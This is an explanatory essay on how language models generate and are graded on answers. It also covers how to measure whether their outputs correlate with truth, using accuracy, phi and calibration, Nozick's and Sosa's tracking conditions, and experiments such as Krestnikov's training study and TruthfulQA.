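# Do the outputs of large language models correlate with truth, and how can the correlation be measured?

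## How a language model produces an answer and how the answer is graded

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to fit a very large body of text, after which it can continue almost any text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to answer factual questions, write software and transcribe speech or scanned pages. The results are often right, although predicting text seems to be a different task from stating truths. To measure how closely the outputs correlate with truth, we need to know how a model produces an answer and how to decide whether the answer is right.

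### One question, from prompt to answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, "Which sport does Michael Jordan play? Answer in one word." The model answered "Basketball".

Before the model runs, a separate program splits the question into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Some models receive the word DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters, an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and a single word can have several entries. For example, "Red", "red" and the same two with a leading space are separate tokens, so *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated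 in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of all four to get the probability of the word.

From the whole of the text so far, the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with four tokens and the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their tokens are actions in a customer-service system, but the arithmetic is the same if the four are sports. (The scores are invented. A real model would presumably put far more weight on basketball.)

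| Token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Baseball | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Golf | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Chess | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The decoder, another piece of software, now picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so the output is "Basketball" at any temperature. Sampling draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 gives "Basketball", and one from there to 0.839 gives "Baseball". About one run in five would therefore answer "Baseball", even though the model, the question and the stored information are the same. Sampling can produce any token with a probability above zero. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), the first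 token of the answer to a yes-or-no question was sometimes "As", the start of "As an AI model I cannot...".

The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again. A longer answer takes many such steps, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given all the text before it. The number of possible answers grows very fast with length. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of 20 tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000.

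No step in this loop checks "Basketball" against the facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that the same probabilities can be used to predict the next token of an existing text or to generate a new one, but that the two uses have different aims. Predicting an existing text well involves spreading probability over several plausible continuations. A decoder that samples from those continuations will sometimes pick a false one.

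The scores can still depend on several steps of internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and found intermediate activity corresponding to Texas. When they suppressed that activity and activated the pattern for California, the output became "Sacramento". They also found a parallel, more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it is unclear how common such chains are.

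### Base models, assistants and models that reason first

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Lindsey and colleagues imitated one by running Claude 3.5 Haiku without its chat formatting on the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". No known athlete has that name, but the model answered "Pickleball". This is a reasonable text prediction, since a sentence that begins this way usually ends with a sport.

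Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, using examples of good replies, human judgments of which reply is better, or automatic rewards. When asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and did not name one. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of internal features (patterns of activity that represent a recognisable concept) that promote a "can't answer" reply. These features are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them, which allows the model to answer "Basketball" for Jordan. When the researchers activated the "known name" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

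This is the closest thing to an internal check in these examples, and it responds to how familiar the name is. A name can be familiar even when the model lacks the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous AI paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it responded with an apology.

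Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write out such steps, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Spelling the word out helps because it adds each letter to the text as a separate token, which the model can use in later steps.

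As Hydari and Iqbal point out, though, the model generates the working token by token, in the same loop as any other text. The working gives the model more computation but no new information about the world. That is enough for the question about the letters of DEEPSEEK, because the prompt contains everything needed. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the condition "If you know", three attempts gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong (the true date is in autumn). No amount of working could derive the right date if the training text never contained it.

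### Where a check on truth can enter

During training, developers can use problems whose answers a program can verify, such as a calculation with a known result or a coding task with tests. They let the model generate many attempts and adjust its parameters so that the attempts that passed become more probable. This affects the probabilities behind every later answer, but the check is not repeated when a user asks a question. Training on human preference ratings also changes these probabilities, but it favors answers that raters approve of, and a rater may approve of a false answer.

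Software around the model can also intervene while the model is answering. It can run code that the model has written and insert the result into the text, so that the next tokens depend on an actual computation. It can query a search engine and insert the pages that come back, or generate several answers and have a second program choose among them. Hydari and Iqbal class all of these as additions around the model, separate from generation itself. An interpreter returns what the code computes, which may be the wrong calculation for the question, while a web page may be false or out of date. In either case, the model still writes the final sentence by drawing tokens, and it can misreport what the tool returned.

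Test results therefore depend heavily on which of these additions were switched on. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions in 42 topics, gave the models no tools or background documents, in order to measure what they could recall on their own. If the models had a search engine, their scores on the same questions would also depend on what they could look up.

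### What counts as a right answer

Grading begins with a claim, a statement that is either true or false. The answer "Basketball", read together with the question, is the claim that Michael Jordan plays basketball. The grader compares the claim with an answer key, the reference answers that the makers of the test fixed in advance. Jackson and colleagues sort the comparison into four outcomes. Their example question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units (Btu) per short ton, to one decimal place, and the answer key gives 24.8.

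| Outcome | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer contains the key or is equivalent to it | 24.8 |
| Partly correct | The answer is accurate and nearly complete, at the wrong level of detail | 25 |
| Wrong | The answer contradicts the key or differs from it in meaning | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | The reply gives no answer, or states that knowledge or context is missing | A reply that the exact value would need looking up |

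Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, so the other three outcomes lower it equally. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

When a test uses more outcomes, the borders between them are a matter of convention. Jackson and colleagues have a category for partly correct answers, while the three-grade scheme in *Cortex* (2026) counts incomplete answers as incorrect. Hedged replies are even harder to classify. For example, asked who first proposed a thought experiment that was in fact Carl Ginet's, a model might reply that it isn't aware of who did, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Jackson and colleagues grade this reply as not attempted, but under the rules in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025), a reply with several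 conflicting answers is incorrect. Both rules are reasonable, but a model that hedges a lot will look more cautious under the first and more error-prone under the second.

### Methods of grading

The simplest grading method is exact match, which counts an output as correct if it is identical to the reference answer or contains it. This suits multiple-choice letters and numbers, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. In one type of task in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, the model has to retrieve the answer from a text, and a paraphrase counts as wrong by design.

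For code, the usual method is the unit test, a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Two programs can rightly both pass even if they share almost no lines. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers.

Transcripts call for a measure of distance. The word error rate counts the words that one would have to substitute, delete or insert to turn the output into the reference transcript, and divides the count by the length of the reference:

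$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If the reference is "the train leaves at nine fifteen" and the output is "the train leaves at nine fifty", the output has one substitution in six words, an error rate of about 17%. Leaving out "the" instead would give the same error rate, although it wouldn't change the departure time.

Long answers are harder to grade because many different texts can be good answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, treat the definition of correctness for open-ended text as an unsolved problem. One common approach is to split the text into claims and grade each one. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), the answer key is a list of reference facts. Recall is the fraction of them that the answer recovers. Precision is the number recovered divided by the sum of that number and the number of additional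 factual points in the answer. An answer that recovers four of five reference facts and adds two other points has a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 4/6, or about 0.67. The two additions lower the precision whether or not they are true. *HeurekaBench* (2026) instead sums up the comparison in a single score from 1 to 5, where a 4 allows missing facts but no incorrect ones.

When there are thousands of answers to grade, a second language model now usually decides whether a paraphrase matches the reference fact. This judge receives the question, the reference answer, the answer to be graded and written instructions, and returns a grade. Jackson and colleagues compared several candidate judges with human graders and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the humans best. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) found two disagreements between human readers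 and the model judge in 300 answers to SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. That rate is low, but the answers were short and therefore easy to compare with the reference. Judges do make mistakes, and reference answers are sometimes wrong too.

### True, correct by the key, faithful to the input

All of these methods measure agreement with an answer key, or with a set of tests that serves as one. Such agreement is different from truth, and both differ from faithfulness, which is agreement with a particular input, such as a recording, an image or a document to be summarised.

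The train announcement can show how truth, faithfulness to the recording and agreement with the answer key differ. Suppose the announcer misreads the timetable and says "nine fifteen", when the train leaves at nine twenty. The person typing the reference transcript then mishears this and writes "nine fifty". If a model outputs "nine fifteen", its answer is faithful to the recording but false about the train, and it is graded wrong because it doesn't match the key. "Nine twenty" would be true but unfaithful, and would also be graded wrong. "Nine fifty" would be graded correct, although it is neither true nor faithful.

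Real grading instructions can also make grades differ slightly from the truth. Jackson and colleagues tell their judge to accept "1.75" for a person's height in metres when the answer key is 1.73, so a strictly false answer can be graded correct. In another of their examples, the question asks for a company's profit in millions of dollars and the key is 28. They count "28.1 million" as only partly correct because it is more detailed than the key. If the company made 28.1 million, the judge has marked down the more accurate figure.

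People often mix the standards too when they discuss "hallucination", the usual word for fluent but false output. Kalai and colleagues separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training text or external reality. The miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK are intrinsic, and the invented birthdays are extrinsic. Which kind matters depends on the task. A court transcript should preserve a witness's false statement, but an encyclopedia should not repeat it as fact.

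## Three meanings of "correlates with truth"

People describe three different things as a correlation with truth: how many of a model's outputs are right, whether its verdicts differ between true and false statements, and whether an output would have been different if the facts had been different. Grading the outputs is enough to measure the first two but not the third. A model can do well on one of the three and fail the others.

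### Accuracy and association

Take 1,000 statements, of which 900 are true. Two models label each statement "true" (accept) or "false" (reject). Model A accepts everything. Model B accepts 830 of the true statements and rejects 70 of the false ones.

| | True statements | False statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A accepts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Model A rejects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B accepts | 830 | 30 | 860 |
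| Model B rejects | 70 | 70 | 140 |

Accuracy here is the share of correct verdicts. Model A has 900 correct acceptances. Model B has 830 correct acceptances and 70 correct rejections, also 900 in total, so both models are 90% accurate.

Association is a statistical link between two things that vary, here the verdict and the truth. For two variables with two values each, the usual measure is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to a two-by-two table:

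$$\varphi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of true statements accepted, $b$ false ones accepted, $c$ true ones rejected and $d$ false ones rejected. Phi is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts carry no information and −1 if every verdict is the wrong way round. For Model B:

$$\varphi = \frac{830 \times 70 - 30 \times 70}{\sqrt{860 \times 140 \times 900 \times 100}} = \frac{56{,}000}{104{,}096} \approx 0.54$$

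For Model A, the formula gives 0/0 because the model never rejects anything, so phi is undefined. We can still reasonably say that there is no association, because a statement has a 90% chance of being true both before and after anyone sees Model A's verdict. An acceptance by Model B raises the chance to 96.5% (830 of 860), and a rejection lowers it to 50% (70 of 140).

Model A's accuracy depends entirely on the mix of true and false statements. If only half the statements were true, Model A would be 50% accurate, and Model B would be 81% accurate if it still accepted true statements and rejected false ones at the same rates. Phi also depends on the mix, and Model B's would rise from 0.54 to 0.64.

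Something close to Model A exists. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business research and asked whether the research had supported each one. GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, was right 80% of the time. But it was right only 16.4% of the time on the hypotheses that the research had not supported, according to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*. If both percentages come from the same set of answers, at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%. Cicek and colleagues adjust for chance by comparing the model with a coin toss, which makes the model look much better than comparing it with that program would. Given the two percentages, phi is at most about 0.36 and could be zero.

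### When the model only asserts

A model that answers "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?" asserts a claim of its own instead of accepting or rejecting a statement from a list. If it answers 1,000 such questions, all 1,000 claims fall in the "accepts" row and the "rejects" row stays empty, as for Model A. Graders can still measure accuracy by counting the right answers, but phi can't be calculated because the verdict never varies.

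To find an association, we need something else that differs from answer to answer. The obvious candidate is confidence, a number that one can take from the token probabilities, from repeated sampling or from the model's own statement. Suppose that a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and that a program sorts the answers by confidence:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
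| High confidence | 830 | 30 | 860 |
| Low confidence | 70 | 70 | 140 |

The numbers are the same as Model B's, so phi is again 0.54, but the columns now contain right and wrong answers instead of true and false statements. Phi therefore measures the association between confidence and correctness. In practice, confidence usually has many levels, so researchers replace phi with AUROC, which doesn't need a cut-off between high and low. Calibration measures whether the confidence numbers are themselves correct, so that 70% of answers given at 70% confidence are right. A model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones well and still be 20 points too high on every answer.

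People have long looked for signals like this in human sources. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that several of them fail for chatbots. A person who writes like a physicist tends to know some physics, but a chatbot writes in an expert's style whether or not the content is right, so its style is little evidence of accuracy. A reader might instead test the chatbot on the part of a topic that they already know. Magnus tried this with ChatGPT 3.5, which gave a fairly good answer on the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed idea in the philosophy of science. It then gave bad answers about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name.

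Magnus also holds that a chatbot's expressions of timidity or confidence are set independently of the claims it makes. If so, hedged answers would be no more likely to be wrong than confident ones. Researchers can test this by grading enough answers and comparing the error rates of hedged and confident answers, but anecdotes about a single thesis can't settle it.

### What tracking adds

An output tracks the truth if it would have been different had the truth been different. This depends on what the model would have said in a situation that didn't happen, so a table of its actual answers isn't enough to show it.

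Tracking can be present when accuracy and association are both absent. Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees too high in a room that stays at exactly 20 °C all day. Every reading is wrong, and the correlation is undefined because neither the temperature nor the reading changes. Yet if the room had been colder, the reading would have been lower. A printed table that overstates every country's population by 10% has only association. Its figures correlate perfectly with the true ones, but they are all wrong and wouldn't change if the populations did. Model A has only accuracy. It would have accepted each true statement even if the statement had been false.

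Philosophers worked out conditions of this kind to explain what knowledge requires beyond a true belief. The best-known version comes from Robert Nozick, in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), a text abridged from his book of 1981. He asks when a person S knows a statement p, and adds two conditions to the requirements that p is true and that S believes it:

- Sensitivity: if p were not true, S would not believe that p.
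- Adherence: if p were true, S would believe that p.

A belief that meets both conditions "tracks the truth" in Nozick's sense. The looser definition of tracking above corresponds to sensitivity alone, and it also covers outputs that are false.

The adherence condition adds a requirement even though p is in fact true, because Nozick reads "if" sentences of this kind, roughly, as claims about the possible situations most like the actual one, which philosophers call the closest possible worlds. S meets the condition only if S would still have the belief if small things had gone differently while p stayed true. Nozick's example is a person floating in a tank whose operators stimulate his brain to make him believe, correctly, that he is in a tank. The belief is sensitive, because he wouldn't have it if he weren't in the tank. But the operators could as easily have given him some other belief,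 so he doesn't know that he is in a tank.

Sensitivity depends only on the closest situations in which p is false. So a remote possibility, such as an evil demon deceiving everyone, doesn't stop Nozick from knowing that he is holding a pen. If he weren't holding one, he would be doing something else in the same city, and he would notice.

The rival condition is safety. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) credits it to a 1999 paper by the philosopher Ernest Sosa and defines it as the condition that p is true in all the closest worlds in which the agent believes p. Sosa (2005), in *Dreams and Skeptics*, states it as "one would believe that p only if it were so that p". For simple "if" statements in logic, safety would be the same as sensitivity, since "if not p, then no belief" and "if belief, then p" are equivalent. For claims about what would have happened, a belief can meet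 one condition and not the other, because the closest situations in which p is false may be quite far from the actual one.

In Sosa's example, he drops a rubbish bag down the chute of his apartment building, and in the lift he believes that it is already in the basement. If it weren't there, it would presumably have snagged on the way down, and he would still believe it was there, so the belief isn't sensitive. But bags almost never snag, so the belief is safe, and Sosa thinks it is plainly knowledge.

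He also applies safety to what he calls deliverances, which include test results, indicator readings and media reports. We can therefore ask whether a language model's output is safe or sensitive without first deciding whether the model has beliefs.

### A stopped clock, a lucky guess and a widely printed fact

In 1948, according to OpenStax's *Knowledge*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. Suppose the clock shows 4:30 and it is 4:30. The clock would still have shown 4:30 if it had been 4:31, so the reading isn't sensitive, and Williams (2018) therefore counts the case as one that Nozick's condition handles well. The reading isn't safe either, because the man could easily have looked a minute later and formed a false belief. The clock does meet the adherence condition, because it shows 4:30 whenever it is 4:30.

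A reading can also be sensitive and still be right only by luck. Williams (2017), in *Still Stuck on the Backward Clock*, argues that one of his own cases meets all of Nozick's conditions without being knowledge. Suppose a clock runs backward, so its readings depend closely on the time but are almost all wrong. It shows 4:30 at exactly half past four and 4:29 a minute later, so it would not have shown 4:30 at any nearby time when it wasn't 4:30.

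When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. If a fourth attempt had produced the right date, it would have been a lucky guess. The answer would not be sensitive, because the model would have given the same date on that random draw even if Kalai had been born on another day. It would also fail adherence, because a different draw would probably have produced another date.

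Taken literally, the safety condition passes even a correct guess of Kalai's date of birth. The date could not easily have been different, so the guess is right in every nearby situation in which the model outputs it. To exclude the guess, we have to ask whether the same method could easily have given any false answer to the question. It could have, since it gave false answers three times. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* notes that the main defenders of safety disagree about how to define a safe belief. The choice of definition matters a great deal for a system that samples its answers.

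Greedy decoding would make the guess repeatable, so it would meet the adherence condition while still being a guess. Repeating a question therefore tests only part of tracking, and ChatGPT often fails even this part. Washington State University reports that when Cicek's team gave ChatGPT each hypothesis ten times in identical words, it was consistently right for only 73% of them.

A model does better with widely reported facts. If Michael Jordan had become famous in another sport, newspapers would have reported that instead, the training text would have been different, and the model's answer would very probably have been different too. The answer is therefore sensitive to the fact, though indirectly. It is also safe, because the fact is stable and the model rarely gives a different answer.

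The chain can break before it reaches the model. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that dense propaganda can leave traces in training text as lasting as those of careful measurement. Thousands of pages repeating a claim that nobody checked would read the same whether or not the claim was true. A model that repeats the claim may be right, but only in the way that the stopped clock is right. Wide repetition helps tie a model's output to the truth only to the extent that someone corrected the text against the facts.

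Neither condition is a useful test for truths that could not have been otherwise. Sosa imagines someone who believes every sum of two-digit numbers he meets, simply because it is a sum. He believes that 22 + 22 = 44. This belief is safe because it could not be false, but he would have believed 22 + 22 = 45 just as readily. He treats sums the way Model A treats statements. To detect this flaw, we have to look at how the same method handles other sums, both correct and incorrect, which means measuring association after all.

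### What can still vary when the weights are fixed

When training ends, the model's parameters, which engineers also call weights, normally stay as they are until the developer trains the model again. Reynolds draws the consequence for tracking. A fact that changes after training has no path to the output unless something else carries it there. He separates two ways in which facts can constrain an answer. "Derivative answerability" is the influence of corrections that people made to the texts before training. "Live answerability" requires a current route, such as a search result, a sensor or a program's output, by which a new discrepancy can reach the answer. (Reynolds also uses the word "truth-tracking", but more loosely than Nozick, for any systematic support for getting things right.)

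His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A regularly calibrated laboratory instrument can produce it, and so can a text-only model, because numbers like this are common in such reports. The sentence means the same thing and may be true in both cases, but only the instrument's reading would change with the sample.

For a model that works from its weights alone, sensitivity therefore depends on whether the texts, and so the weights, would have been different if the fact had been different before training. We can be fairly sure they would have been for Jordan's sport. For an obscure fact, we would need to train a second model on altered text to find out. The model is not sensitive to changes after training, so if a country moves its capital next month, the model will go on naming the old one.

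Training on problems with automatic checks doesn't remove this limit. As Reynolds notes, a model that has learned arithmetic this way still can't determine whether today's figure in a ledger is correct.

Safety remains easier to examine, since it concerns what could easily have happened. The random draw could have been different, or the user could have worded the question another way, and a tester can vary both. The world can also change. A model may correctly name the prime minister today and be wrong after next week's election. In this respect it is much like the stopped clock, although its answers go out of date more slowly than the clock's, which is wrong within a minute. Most of what a model learned about geography, for example, will still be right in ten years.

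The prompt changes with every use, but the weights don't. A model can respond to a new document, recording or image, and experimenters can test this by altering a page and checking whether the transcript changes with it. Such an output tracks the input, including any errors in it.

Search and other tools add live routes, but a test of sensitivity has to specify the method being tested. In Nozick's example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. Had he been ill, relatives would have told her he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway, though seeing him surely gives her knowledge. Nozick's solution was to hold the method fixed, and *Modal Security* (2020) also defines safety relative to the method actually used. Similarly, a model that reads an exchange rate from a current web page might have answered from memory if the search had failed. The answer from the page can be sensitive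 to the rate even though the answer from memory would not have been. Search doesn't guarantee a live route, however, and Reynolds lists the ways it can fail, including an out-of-date index and a passage that matches the question's wording but not its content.

### Which measure suits which question

Someone who will use every answer without checking needs to know the model's accuracy, because it gives the share of errors to expect. The figure holds only for questions like those in the test. Magnus doubts that any single percentage makes sense for chatbots, since the rate of true outputs depends on the model, its version, the topic and the wording of the prompt. This is a good reason not to quote one number for "ChatGPT", but one can still measure the accuracy of a particular version on a particular set of questions.

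To decide which answers to check, a person needs association rather than accuracy. An editor might have time to check only 140 of the 1,000 answers in the confidence table above. If they picked 140 at random, they would find about 14 of the 100 errors. If they checked the 140 answers with low confidence, they would find 70, and correcting those would bring the number of right answers to 970.

Sosa's discussion of clocks supports the same policy. A clock that works only for brief periods can still give knowledge to someone who trusts it only when they hear it ticking. Someone who ignores the ticking may read the same correct time without gaining knowledge. A language model's confidence could serve the same purpose as the ticking if it correlates with correctness and the user pays attention to it.

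Tracking matters when the facts may differ from what the training text suggests. A doctor who asks what a guideline recommends can do well with an accurate model, and better with one that looks the guideline up. A doctor who asks about the lead level in a patient's blood needs an output that would have been different if the level had been different. Reynolds predicts that search will help mainly with questions like the one about the guideline, and a measuring tool mainly with questions about an individual patient. He proposes testing a model with each aid on both kinds of question, but reports no results from a real model.

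## Why predicting text yields true statements, and where it should fail

Developers train a base model to predict text, whether the text is true or false. If its answers are still right far more often than guesses would be, the truth must come from the text itself. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. People write true answers more often than chance would produce them.
2. True accounts of the same thing agree with one another, while false ones scatter.
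3. A good predictor gives high probability to whatever the texts agree on.

If all three hold, likely text tends to be true, as a by-product of prediction.

The first premise is a weaker claim than it sounds. "Chance" here means picking at random from the plausible answers, which for a birthday is right one time in 365. People could get nine birthdays out of ten wrong and still do much better than chance.

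The argument depends mostly on the claim that errors are scattered across many different wrong answers. Suppose that 100 documents give the year in which a bridge opened. Forty have the right year, and the other 60 are split evenly between six wrong years. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the right year a probability of 40% and each wrong year 10%. Greedy decoding then outputs the right year every time, although most of the documents are wrong. Sampling at temperature 1 outputs the right year in only 40% of runs. If the 60 documents had all copied the same mistake, greedy decoding would output that mistake every time.

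### How a model might combine many human answers

An essay by AI researcher Owain Evans, written as a dialogue, describes how this could work in a large model. He calls it "quick takes" and reports no new experiments, so the essay offers a possible mechanism rather than evidence for one.

Evans suspects that when a model answers without first writing out any reasoning, it usually gives an answer because texts such as Wikipedia gave it. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly denied that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, and Evans is confident that it hadn't evaluated the proof first. If a user then asks for a justification, the model may produce a good one, but that justification did not cause the original answer.

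Evans, developing an idea he credits to Andrew Trask, describes the model's answer as a majority vote among the training documents rather than a copy of a single author. Documents that resemble the prompt count for more, and wrong answers tend to cancel out or lose the vote. Post-training for truthfulness then gives more weight to the kinds of document that led to truthful answers. Averaging many people's forecasts works in a loosely similar way. The average can beat most of the individual forecasters, but it fails when they all share the same bias.

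Evans thinks the voting picture is inaccurate as it stands, because models can answer elementary maths questions they have never seen. They also do some reasoning internally. For example, a model can tell whether President Eisenhower was born before George Orwell by comparing their birth dates, even if no document makes that comparison. GPT-4 struggled with such questions, however, when the birth years were close.

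According to Evans, when a model writes out its reasoning, the steps are more likely to determine the answer, though a model sometimes doesn't follow the reasoning it writes. The by-product argument can then apply to the steps instead of the answer. For example, perhaps no document contains a particular long multiplication, but thousands show the same way to carry a digit.

### Training on right and wrong solutions

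Ordinary web text is poorly suited to testing whether models favour true answers over scattered errors, because true and false answers there also differ in frequency and style. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed these differences by generating the training text. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

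One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the random condition, the wrong solution contained an arbitrary slip that led to an answer such as 2x + 11. In the coherent condition, the wrong solutions to all problems of a type followed the same false rule. For example, the rule a(b + c) = ab + c turns the expression into 6x + 5 − 4x, which simplifies to 2x + 5.

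Krestnikov then measured how much probability the trained model gave to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

Half of the solutions to each problem in the training text were correct. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would therefore be correct 50% of the time, regardless of how its errors were distributed. The null value is the result expected if training gives correct solutions no advantage beyond their frequency, which here is 50%.

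The usual test exaggerates the effect because it compares the correct solution with only one wrong solution. Suppose that half the solutions in the training text are correct and the rest are split evenly among 12 errors, and that the model can't predict which error will appear. If it reproduces these frequencies, it gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error about 4%. The correct solution then wins every comparison with a single error, with 92% of the pair's combined probability, even though the model gives correct solutions no more probability than their share of the training text.

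The results for the main set of problems show how much the choice of test matters:

| Parameters | Correct share, against all possible random errors | Correct share, against the one random error in the text | Pairs in which the correct solution scored higher | Correct share, against the coherent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
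| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, correct solutions had a real advantage over random errors, but it was 9 percentage points, much smaller than the 28 and 37 suggested by the two simpler tests. Correct solutions had no advantage over those that followed the coherent false rule. The coherent rule's apparent small lead arises because its solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share at the largest size was 49.3%.

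A small model spreads probability over many texts that were not in its training data, including most of the possible errors, so the low figures for small models don't imply a preference for errors. In a related experiment without any false solutions in training, the smallest model still gave only 64.1% to the correct solutions, while the largest gave them 99.7%. A second set of problems gave almost the same result at 86 million parameters (59.4%), but the advantage already appeared at 12 million.

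Krestnikov also varied the ratio of correct to incorrect solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct share was 36.1%, well above the 20% that frequency alone would give. When 60% of the solutions followed a coherent false rule, the smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%.

The result seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share against random errors was 54.5% to 56.8%. It fell to 43.1% to 44.7% when a digit visible in the problem determined which error appeared. But the models still gave the correct solution a higher probability than the false one that the digit picked out, so the drop may only reflect less certain predictions about the arithmetic.

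One false rule was an exception. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication and left the later steps correct, and the model favored the correct answers over it, with a correct share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result, but it means we can't conclude that training never filters out a consistent error.

Krestnikov also let the models write their own solutions with greedy decoding. At 86 million parameters, the models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of 500 test problems, and those trained with a coherent rule solved 35.5%. He doesn't count this as evidence that the models prefer correct solutions, since a correct solution can be the most likely output merely because the errors split the remaining probability. That is right for his question, but the split still helps someone who only wants the correct answer, as in the bridge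 example.

Krestnikov's evidence that training favours truth over scattered errors is modest. It comes from a single-author preprint about tiny models, and he makes no claims about commercial ones. He has withdrawn three claims from the first version after his own controls contradicted them, including the claim that the effect appears at every size. A 413-million-parameter model of an older design had a correct share of only 51.2%, so the advantage may depend on the architecture. He found no advantage for truth over the main coherent rules at any size he tried, or in a test on Wikipedia paragraphs in which he replaced names consistently, such as every "France" with "Japan".

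### When people share the same error

People often make the same mistakes because they learn them from one another. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. They call a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if the training text makes it likely. A model that predicts text better should produce more of these falsehoods.

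Their results fitted this. The smallest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, answered a question about what happens if you smash a mirror with only that you smash a mirror, while the largest version's answer was seven years of bad luck. Across the whole test, GPT-3's share of truthful answers fell from 37.0% with 350 million parameters to 20.4% with 175 billion. The best result for any model was 58%, from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

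Lin and colleagues counted "I have no comment" as truthful in these percentages, so a model could score well by saying little. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, against 87% of the person's. On this stricter measure, the larger GPT-3 was slightly better than the smallest one, at 18.2% against 14.2%. It gave more false answers largely because it more often asserted something relevant.

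The questions were also hard by design. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of them from a larger set by removing the ones that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. But a similar family of models, not used for this filtering, also became less truthful with size. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. The form of the questions therefore can't explain most of the errors, and imitation is the more plausible cause.

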